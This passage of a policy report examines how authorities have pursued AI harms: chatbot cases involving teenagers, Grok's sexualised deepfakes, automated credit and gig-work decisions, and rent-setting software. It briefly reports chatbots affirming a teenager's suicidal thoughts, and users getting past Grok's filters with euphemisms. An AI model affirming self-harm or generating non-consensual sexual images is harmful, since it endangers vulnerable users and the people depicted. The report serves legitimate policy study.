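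Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) makes a broader version of the free speech argument, though it is about the FTC's draft statement on accuracy. It relies on *Brown*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection, and argues that the design choices behind a chatbot deserve the same protection. *Brown* is a difficult precedent for the states. The Court struck down a ban on selling violent games to minors, partly because the research did not show that the games caused aggression. But a video game does not give a particular teenager personal advice about suicide, and courts have upheld a conviction of someone who did that by text message and phone.

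OpenAI has relied more on causation. In its November 2025 response to the Raine family's lawsuit, it denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around the safeguards. The last point may not help OpenAI much against the states, which object partly to how easily a teenager could get around the safeguards.

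A company's argument that it didn't cause the harm is a weaker defence against a consumer protection claim by a state than against a claim by a grieving family. To get an order for deception, Florida needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that they caused a particular death. But Florida has made its case harder by also suing for negligence and strict liability, which require it to prove causation. For example, it blames ChatGPT for helping a student who killed two people at Florida State University, but he could easily have found some of the information ChatGPT gave him elsewhere, such as when the student union was busiest.

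No court appears to have ruled on either defence in the states' own cases against Character.AI or OpenAI.

### Whether consumer law can require a safer chatbot

A deception case mostly produces more honest marketing. If Florida won only on deception, OpenAI could stop describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, add some warnings and leave the product unchanged. Parents would be better informed, but a teenager who already used ChatGPT every night would probably notice no difference.

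Unfairness law can go further. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, had acted unfairly by switching on voice and text chat for children by default. The settlement required Epic to switch them off by default. A state could seek a similar order about ChatGPT's memory feature or its alerts to parents. Because Epic settled, the case does not establish that a court would impose such an order on an unwilling company.

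The states would probably do better by challenging specific features than by arguing that ChatGPT as a whole is dangerous, since a court would weigh its many harmless uses against the harm. Remembering a teenager's suicidal thoughts and agreeing with them has few such benefits. Specific orders would also be easier to defend against free speech challenges. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. An order to check ages before sexual conversations would fit that ruling much better than a general ban on harmful answers.

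Florida is asking for much more. Its complaint seeks limits on collecting minors' data as well as an end to the safety claims, according to the privacy group EPIC. In September 2026 the state also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No decision on the request appears to be public. A consumer protection statute gives a judge very little guidance on which guardrails a new model needs. California, New York and Connecticut have addressed some of this uncertainty by passing companion chatbot laws.

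### How long users waited

Italy blocked Replika after it had been available for more than five years, and issued the fine 26 months later. The Garante still acted much sooner than its American counterparts. Garcia's son died in February 2024, but Kentucky did not sue Character.AI until January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI almost 14 months after Raine's death.

The companies changed their products before any state won an order. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Raine's parents sued, in the same month that the FTC issued its information demands. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, when it was already facing private lawsuits, investigations by several states and the FTC study. It is impossible to say how much each of these pressures contributed, but the families sued first and seem to deserve much of the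 credit.

Larger state coalitions have won design changes through settlements. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement came almost three years after the main group of lawsuits. If the OpenAI cases take as long to resolve, many of the teenagers in the complaints will be adults by then.

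Kentucky may never collect much money from Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. US bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a case to stop unlawful conduct, but the state must wait with other creditors to collect any penalty. According to Brinsa, one potential buyer is willing to pay $10 million for the app and other assets, including the chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those histories without asking users for permission again.

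Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with privacy and child safety. They pointed out that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could remove them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of users' chats, TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported. If the bankruptcy court makes the limits on minors a condition of the sale, they could become binding before any court decides whether Character.AI broke Kentucky's consumer law.

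## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people who may never have used it, whereas Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT mostly put their own users at risk. Around New Year 2026, Grok's users used it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared on X, the social network in the same corporate group. Authorities in the UK, Canada, the EU, Ireland and California opened six investigations in January and February. By early December, only Canada's privacy commissioner appears to have published findings.

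### The editing button and the restrictions

Grok comes in three versions: a chatbot built into X, a separate app and website, and the @Grok account, which people can tag in an X thread. Anything @Grok makes in a public thread is public by default. The other two versions show a picture only to the user, unless the user posts it or shares a link. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, whose report has the fullest account of the episode, @Grok could edit pictures by about April 2025. That July, xAI gave all three versions a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph.

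On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. X and xAI blamed the sexualised images that followed on "adversarial users", who they said had used innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" to get past the filters. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts more of the blame on the company, arguing that it removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

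The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged about 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. xAI introduced the main restrictions on 8 January, when it stopped @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying X subscribers. It did not block such images in the other two versions of Grok until 14 January.

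Estimates of how many images Grok made vary. Press reports put the total at 1.8 million between 29 December and 8 January, and the rate at more than 6,000 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated about 3 million over the same period, including more than 23,000 of children. AI Forensics, another non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 400 showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

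These figures don't all measure the same thing. The people in minimal clothing in the AI Forensics figure may be invented or may be consenting adults, so it is not a count of victims. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but whether each one was illegal depends on the picture and on the country's law. X's own figure is much smaller. By 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, a count that excludes anything nobody reported. xAI said it had no reliable way to give a figure for its separate app and website. The commissioner did not choose between the estimates, because the companies had not denied that the images existed.

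### Why Canada held the companies responsible

The commissioner opened the investigation on 15 January and reported on 11 June. One question was whether privacy law covers fake pictures. PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for business, protects "information about an identifiable individual". The commissioner treated a fake nude as the personal information of the person it appears to show, even though it gives false information about their body. It would be odd for the law to protect a stolen photograph but not a convincing fake of the same scene.

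The commissioner's guidelines generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions. People who post a beach photo for friends do not expect a stranger to have a chatbot undress them in it, and someone else may have posted the photo. They can lose a job or be blackmailed over the resulting picture. X and xAI acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent from the people in the pictures.

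The companies' main defence was that users were responsible. They argued that users collected and used the personal information, because users chose the photos and wrote the prompts. They added that users did this for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, so PIPEDA did not require the companies to get consent. Ferguson had made a similar point about Rytr when he compared its writing tool to pencils and printers.

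The comparison works less well for Grok. A pencil maker never receives the drawing, but xAI receives the photograph, generates the new picture and, if someone has tagged @Grok, posts it from an account it runs. The commissioner pointed to xAI's privacy policy, under which it collects users' prompts and images, and Grok's responses, in order to provide the service. The companies were running a business, even if the user's purpose was personal.

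This reasoning could also apply to many ordinary edits, because xAI receives the photograph when somebody asks Grok to brighten a friend's wedding picture. But the commissioner ruled only on sexualised deepfakes, and implied consent might be enough for harmless edits.

The commissioner also found that a reasonable person would not consider the companies' use of people's information appropriate. X and xAI replied that they had never intended Grok to make such images. The commissioner accepted that they had a genuine business interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that allows sexualised deepfakes without consent, and found that they could have offered a similar product at a similar cost with strong safeguards from the start. The commissioner acknowledged that checking the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on a site like X, but said companies cannot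 use a difficulty they created as an excuse.

Both companies had assessed the privacy risks, but not very well. X assessed the image model it introduced in December 2024, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after its launch. In the update, X cited the episode as evidence that its incident response worked. xAI did not assess @Grok separately because it saw the account as just another way to reach the same service. This overlooked the main difference, that @Grok posts its pictures publicly. xAI also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

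The companies refused to suspend Grok Imagine but agreed to a yearly independent audit and offered quarterly reports on how well their safeguards work. They also described new measures, such as better detection of requests to remove clothing. The commissioner was encouraged but wanted proof, and the companies had said only that these measures "will improve" detection. X also reported that its January changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the original number, so many violations could have remained.

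The commissioner cannot fine companies or issue binding orders, so the next step would be the Federal Court, which can take years. In the case about Facebook data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, the commissioner published findings in April 2019 but did not win in the Federal Court of Appeal until September 2024. No court action by the commissioner over Grok appears to be public.

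### The Online Safety Act and standalone chatbots

Other authorities have stronger powers, but none of them has reached a decision.

| Authority | Law | Formal action began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act | 12 January | Open, with a narrower scope since October |
| California Attorney General | State law | Mid-January | Sent a cease and desist letter; no known lawsuit |
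| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | Open |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | UK GDPR | 3 February | No published findings |
| Data Protection Commission (DPC), Ireland | GDPR | February | No published decision |
| Virginia and Oregon Attorneys General | State consumer protection laws | 23 November | Lawsuits pending |

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act in 2023 mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so it is neither a general statute nor an AI-specific law. The Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing them, and remove them quickly. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious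 cases, it can ask a court to block the site.

In February Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images made with the separate Grok service. The Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the act applies to a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot generates.

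If a man tags @Grok on X and asks it to undress a colleague in a photograph, other users can see the result, and X has a duty under the Online Safety Act to deal with it. If he makes the same picture on Grok's website and keeps it to himself, the act does not generally require xAI to prevent it. The act's rules on age checks may apply if the picture is pornographic, but they are meant to stop children seeing pornography and don't protect the colleague. The man may be breaking the law, because a ban on creating such images took effect on 6 February, but the ban doesn't give Ofcom the power to make xAI build a better filter.

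Data protection law does not have this gap, because xAI uses the colleague's personal data in both cases. The ICO (2026) is investigating X's Irish company and xAI over whether they built proper safeguards into Grok. A general statute therefore covers more of the harm than a law Parliament passed specifically for online safety. But the ICO does not appear to have announced any result in the ten months since it opened the case.

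Ofcom's case has meanwhile become narrower. In February it announced that it would test X and Grok with its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. It also looked at whether children could see pornography on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that accounts X had not verified as adult could sometimes still see pornography that its age checks were meant to block. X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it.

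On 14 October Ofcom stopped examining whether X had broken its duties to children, without reaching a decision. The fix is an improvement, but Ofcom said the fault it corrected was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case. It is still investigating how X handled illegal images. If it thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. It promised another update before the end of the year.

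### Brussels, Dublin and the American states

The European Commission is using the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should therefore have assessed them all.

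Vergnolle's argument seems strongest for the Edit Image button, which xAI put on pictures across X. The DSA requires a platform to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. If the Commission lets X leave Grok out, other platforms could avoid scrutiny of their chatbots in the same way. Vergnolle also questions whether the EU needed its new ban on nudification apps more than enforcement of its existing rules.

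X's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland's DPC is handling the GDPR investigation, which concerns what happened to the personal data of the people in the pictures. In an overlapping case under the DSA, the Commission is examining whether X managed the risks to the public. Either case could lead to a large fine, and the DSA's maximum, 6% of worldwide turnover, is higher than the GDPR's.

In the United States, state attorneys general first responded with letters. California's opened an investigation in mid-January and demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general from other states and territories made similar demands (North Carolina Attorney General, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). They also wanted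 every X user to be able to stop Grok from editing their content (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). Such a setting would be more reliable than a filter that has to recognise every euphemism, but it would not help someone without an X account.

Virginia and Oregon were the first of those states to sue, ten months after the scandal (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). Both lawsuits rely on consumer protection law and accuse the companies of removing safeguards from Grok (Focal News, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes*, 2026). The company replied that it condemned such content and would pursue "bad actors" (Focal News, *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery*, 2026).

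Consumer law is an awkward fit because many of the people in the pictures were never Grok's customers. The states' best evidence may be about how the companies designed and sold the tool. They allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If they prove that, the companies will find it harder to blame the images solely on users who got around the filters. But the states would still have to address the difference between a tool for making nude images and one for making them of real people without their consent.

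### What changed Grok

xAI introduced its first restrictions on 8 January, before any of the six investigations had begun. By then the images had been in the news for about a week. Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January, and the ICO had said on 7 January that it was seeking urgent information from X and xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10–11 January. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, and California opened one soon afterwards. On 14 January xAI extended its ban on sexualised images of real people to every version of Grok.

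The regulators who acted in those ten days probably deserve some credit, especially for the second round of restrictions, though bad publicity and the risk of losing access to whole countries may have mattered more. The investigations by Canada, the Commission, the ICO and the DPC came too late to have caused either round. They may have encouraged the company to keep improving its safeguards, and Canada at least got it to promise to provide figures regularly.

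The early restrictions seem to have had a large effect. AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in close to 10% of the images it sampled on 13–14 January, down from more than half around New Year. Most of that fall must have come before xAI restricted the other two versions, so the limits on @Grok probably account for much of it. The number of such images may have fallen even further than their share, because non-subscribers could no longer use @Grok to make pictures.

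But in June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. Some of the pictures may have dated from before January, in which case the company had left them online for five months. The website is part of the separate Grok service, for which xAI could not give Canada's commissioner any figures.

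Private lawsuits could put more financial pressure on the company behind Grok than regulators have so far. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which became the parent of X and xAI in February, estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to list its shares. In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato has sued xAI. Her case could decide whether a developer is liable for the sexualised images its users generate, according to *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

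The Canadian commissioner considered the harm covered by privacy law, but the law's formal procedures were too slow to stop it. The investigation took just under five months, which is quick for one of its kind, but the worst of the episode lasted about two weeks. European authorities could act faster. Italy's Garante blocked Replika and ChatGPT before it had finished investigating them, and in 2024 the DPC went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. The DPC does not appear to have sought an urgent order over the images.

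A regulator could have prevented more of the harm by examining the button before xAI launched it. The DPC reviews many AI products before launch, but companies take part voluntarily. The GDPR requires a company to consult the regulator before launch only if the company's own assessment finds that a high risk will remain despite its safeguards. xAI rated the risk as low in the assessment it gave Canada's commissioner. If it did the same in Europe, it had no duty to consult the DPC.

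## Automated decisions about credit, work and benefits

Someone who is denied a loan, a shift or a benefit may never learn that software made the decision. European authorities can challenge such decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, while American authorities mostly use credit and discrimination law. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has read Article 22 broadly since 2023, but the article still mainly helps people who already suspect that software was used to make a decision about them.

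### When a credit score is a decision

The leading case began when a lender turned down a German woman, called OQ in court papers. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had supplied a score estimating how likely she was to meet her payments. It calculates scores by grouping people with similar characteristics and assuming that each will behave like the rest of the group. OQ's score was 85.96%, according to PPC Land. SCHUFA classed that as a clearly increased to high risk, according to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce.

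OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. She then challenged the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

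In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision and the lender could have said that it had no information. The court also held that Article 22 bans such decisions, with exceptions, even if the person affected never invokes it.

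The judgment depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. The CJEU accepted that finding, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. A bank that often lends to people with low scores could argue that its own staff make the decisions.

SCHUFA still needed one of the exceptions, such as a law permitting the decision. The Wiesbaden court thought only a German statute on scoring could provide one, but doubted that it did, because the statute regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

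### What the applicant can find out

The second ruling concerned a much smaller contract. An Austrian mobile phone company refused to sell a customer, CK, a €10-a-month plan because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her information that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not properly explained its rating, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK had to sue again.

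In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for them to understand which data the company used and to contest the result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome.

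If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the law was incompatible with the GDPR.

Together, the two rulings let OQ, who was refused a loan, demand an explanation directly from SCHUFA. Because the lender relied heavily on her score, SCHUFA made a decision about her when it calculated the score. It has to tell her which facts counted and how much they mattered. For example, it might say that her score would have been 94% if she had not opened two credit cards the previous year. She could then point out that one of the cards belonged to somebody else with the same name. SCHUFA could withhold its formula, but not simply by declaring it a secret. Even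 if SCHUFA corrected the score, neither ruling would require the lender to give her the loan.

In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled in OQ's favour. It found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind her score, and told the Hesse authority to enforce her rights, PPC Land reports. The ruling came seven years after she had complained to the authority, and she had probably stopped needing the loan long before then.

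Germany's Federal Court of Justice made such cases easier to prove in October 2026 but limited who can bring them. One claimant had received a SCHUFA letter in 2023 that listed his scores without explaining them. His stated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries from the same bank. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court held that he could demand an explanation only if a company had relied heavily on a score to decide about a contract with him. He does not need to see the company's internal files to prove this. If SCHUFA sent a score and a refusal followed shortly afterwards, the court will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

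The ruling only partly favoured SCHUFA. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the court sent four cases back to Dresden, but Pfitzer explains that the court also considered the 2023 letter inadequate wherever an automated decision had taken place. SCHUFA would then have to explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the types against each other.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, criticises the court for giving people a right to see how the system works only after it has harmed them. Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), has likewise held that a mere possibility of harm is not enough. This follows fairly naturally from the wording of Article 22, which concerns decisions with significant effects. But Hubrig is right about the consequences, because someone planning to apply for a mortgage cannot use this right to find and fix a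 problem with their score beforehand.

Politicians have also been rewriting the rules. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had complained that the draft banned all use of addresses and still failed to provide legal certainty. The European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a ban with limited exceptions into a more permissive rule, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped the proposal.

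### Fines over credit cards and delivery work

German authorities have fined at least two companies for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a customer with a high income and a good credit record and the bank gave him only general information about scoring. The bank accepted the fine. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 for not properly answering questions from several customers with good credit whom its software had turned down. The dates of the Hamburg refusals do not seem to be public, so it is hard to say how long those customers waited. Both cases depended on customers who were confident enough in their finances to find the refusal suspicious.

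Italy's Garante has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo. Foodinho's software assigned orders to riders and scored each rider, based partly on customers' ratings and on how much the rider worked at busy times. Riders with higher scores could choose their shifts first. A rider with a few bad ratings could therefore lose the best-paid hours, and with them the chance to improve the score.

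The Garante inspected Foodinho in 2019 and fined it €2.6 million in June 2021. The company had not properly told riders how the algorithms worked, and it had not checked that its ratings were accurate and fair. Riders also could not get a human to review a decision, such as one excluding them from work, according to GRC World Forums. The Garante ordered the company to fix these problems.

The Garante found similar failings when it next investigated Foodinho. After a rider died during a delivery in October 2022, the company's system sent an automatic message closing his account for breaking its terms. The decision by Garante Privacy (2024) shows that inspectors visited several times between December 2022 and July 2023, but the Garante did not issue its second fine, of €5 million, until November 2024. By then the software had been judging riders for at least five years, and the second case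 covered more than 35,000 of them. The Garante again ordered Foodinho to let riders have decisions reviewed by a person, and Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) adds that the company had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings.

Foodinho said it would not contest the second set of orders and would pay a reduced fine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Italian law lets a company settle by complying and paying half. *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* discusses what appears to be the court case over the first fine, in which Italy's highest court partly upheld the Garante's appeal against a Milan judgment and sent the matter back. No final result appears to be public.

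Glovo eventually abolished the incentive system, but in a way that has made it harder for riders to prove their claims. Four of them are suing Foodinho for recognition as employees and for back pay from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the company's Italian manager told a Milan court that it had deleted all data about riders' shifts, on the advice of its own privacy officer. LaPresse (2026) reports that the deletion began in May 2025 and left the company unable to produce records the judge had requested. The GDPR tells companies not to keep data longer than they need it, but the riders needed this data to support their claims.

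Riders have done better when unions and prosecutors acted for them as a group. A manual by the union NIdiL CGIL (2026) lists Palermo and Turin court rulings against Uber Eats and Glovo over the transparency of their algorithms. The Palermo judges treated failing to give unions information about the algorithms as anti-union conduct. A union can ask how the software treats all riders, whereas Article 22 entitles a rider to an explanation of decisions about them.

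Milan prosecutors have gone further, using the law on labour exploitation to place Foodinho under judicial control. Prima Pagina News' *Deliveroo come Glovo* (2026) reported that they did the same to its competitor Deliveroo in February 2026. In August they opposed Foodinho's request to lift the control. According to USB's *Rider* (2026), a statement by another union, they wanted the company to first recognise the hours riders actually work and give them the right kind of contract. Those changes would matter more to most riders than a better explanation of their score.

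### The Dutch benefits scandal

From about 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of containing mistakes or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Between 2016 and 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials often did not know why the model had selected a family. Many parents then had to repay tens of thousands of euros because of small errors in their paperwork, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

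The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December. It found that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality, in the risk model and elsewhere, was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should also have deleted its records of people's second nationality in 2014, but it still held them for about 1.4 million people in 2018. The fine came roughly three years after the model had stopped using nationality.

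In April 2022 the data protection authority imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over the tax authority's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list ran for more than six years, until February 2020, and contained over 270,000 people. Some who had done nothing wrong could not get a payment plan for their debts because they were on it. The blacklist covered taxes as well as benefits, so its victims were not only the parents caught up in the childcare scandal.

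Neither fine relied on Article 22, and a case based on it would have been difficult. The software chose whom to investigate, but an official demanded repayment, so the tax authority could have argued, much as SCHUFA did, that the decision was not fully automated. After the SCHUFA judgment, a court might ask how much the officials relied on the risk score. The data protection authority had a simpler case under the basic principles of data protection law, because it only had to show that officials had no right to use people's nationality in this way.

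The fines achieved little, since they moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament had exposed the scandal first. The data protection authority's investigation was still useful to the parents, because it officially confirmed in July 2020 that the tax authority had discriminated.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that turns someone down must usually tell them within 30 days, and either give the specific main reasons or say that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The lender must send this notice, known as an adverse action notice, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The American rule is better than Article 22 in this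 respect, because applicants do not have to prove that software was involved.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applied the rule to AI in 2022, saying that lenders could not use a model too complex for them to explain. The next year it added that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real one was different. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped could not just cite "purchasing history".

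The bureau has retreated since the change of administration in 2025. That May it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. It also tried to dismiss most of its staff, and in November it proposed removing disparate impact claims from its credit discrimination rules. These claims challenge policies that unintentionally put one group at a disadvantage. Lenders still have to give reasons because an act of Congress requires it, but they have less reason to expect the bureau to check.

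In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by Massachusetts under the state's consumer protection law and the federal credit act. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. The state also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, did not test its models for discrimination, and gave inaccurate reasons for refusals.

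The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, keep written rules on how it uses them, and report regularly to the attorney general. It binds only the company that signed it, as the FTC's consent orders do, but unlike the European explanation cases it addresses the model as a whole.

### Why good explanations can hide discrimination

An applicant who is refused credit can receive a truthful explanation and still not discover that the lender discriminates. Suppose a lender approves 70% of its white applicants and 55% of its Black applicants, largely because it marks down applicants from certain colleges. It tells each person it refuses that graduates of their college often default. The explanation is accurate, but it doesn't show the applicant how the lender treats everyone else. Somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern.

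According to Pfitzer, the German Federal Court held that the GDPR gives people no right to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. Complaints to consumer groups also provide limited evidence. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, describes striking cases from the federation's advice centres but warns that they cannot show how common the problems are.

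The GDPR requires companies to tell people in advance that they use automated decisions, but this information tends to appear in a privacy notice that few applicants read. A person who applies for 50 jobs and hears nothing has no particular reason to go back and read each notice. The Berlin and Hamburg customers at least knew they had been refused. Newer laws, including New York City's hiring law, Colorado's AI law and the EU's high-risk rules, have tried in different ways to put more of the burden on companies.

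Discrimination law can deal with patterns better. In a disparate impact case, claimants use statistics to show that a practice harms a protected group, without having to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The company can defend the practice if it has a good enough business reason. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Claimants still need the company's data, and lenders often do not record race. American law generally forbids them to ask about it outside mortgage lending, so investigators have to estimate it from names and addresses.

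The most important American employment case of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none. One rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says employers make the hiring decisions.

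Workday's argument resembles SCHUFA's, and a federal judge in California treated it similarly, ruling in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed over part of their hiring to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

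No trial or final ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026. Mobley still has to show that the software disadvantaged older applicants, and a quick rejection in the middle of the night proves only that no human read his application. The case could give the claimants access to evidence about how the software treated all applicants, which none of them could have got by asking one employer why it had rejected them. But applicants have to opt in to the age claim, so they too must first learn that Workday's software may have screened them.

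## Competition law: rent-setting software and AI assistants on WhatsApp

Like the recruitment software in Mobley's case, rent-setting software from the Texas company RealPage advised many competing businesses at once. The US Justice Department and several states accused RealPage of helping landlords charge more than they could have if they had competed. Authorities in Italy, Brazil and Brussels have pursued Meta for shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. No authority has yet won a final ruling against either company, but those pursuing Meta used temporary orders to intervene much earlier than US authorities did over rents.

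### How a shared program can raise rents

Landlords can see the rents their rivals advertise, but usually not what tenants pay after discounts or how many leases are about to end. RealPage collected this kind of nonpublic information from its customers and used it to recommend rents.

Suppose two neighbouring buildings, Ash House and Birch Court, each have 100 similar flats. Ash House's monthly income depends on the rents at both buildings.

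| Rents | Flats Ash House lets | Ash House's income |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | 95 | $190,000 |
| Ash charges $2,100, Birch charges $2,000 | 85 | $178,500 |
| Both charge $2,100 | 93 | $195,300 |
| Ash charges $2,000, Birch charges $2,100 | 100 | $200,000 |

Both owners would earn more if they both charged $2,100, because few tenants would leave the neighbourhood over $100. But an owner who raised the rent alone would lose $11,500 a month. Even if both raised it, each would be tempted to go back to $2,000 to fill the empty flats. Competition therefore keeps rents at $2,000. The owners could avoid competing by agreeing to charge $2,100, but that would be illegal.

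A shared program can have the same effect without the owners meeting for lunch. It has data from both buildings, so it can calculate that tenants would have nowhere cheaper to go if both owners charged $2,100, and it recommends that rent to both. For this to work, each owner only has to expect that the other will usually follow the recommendation too.

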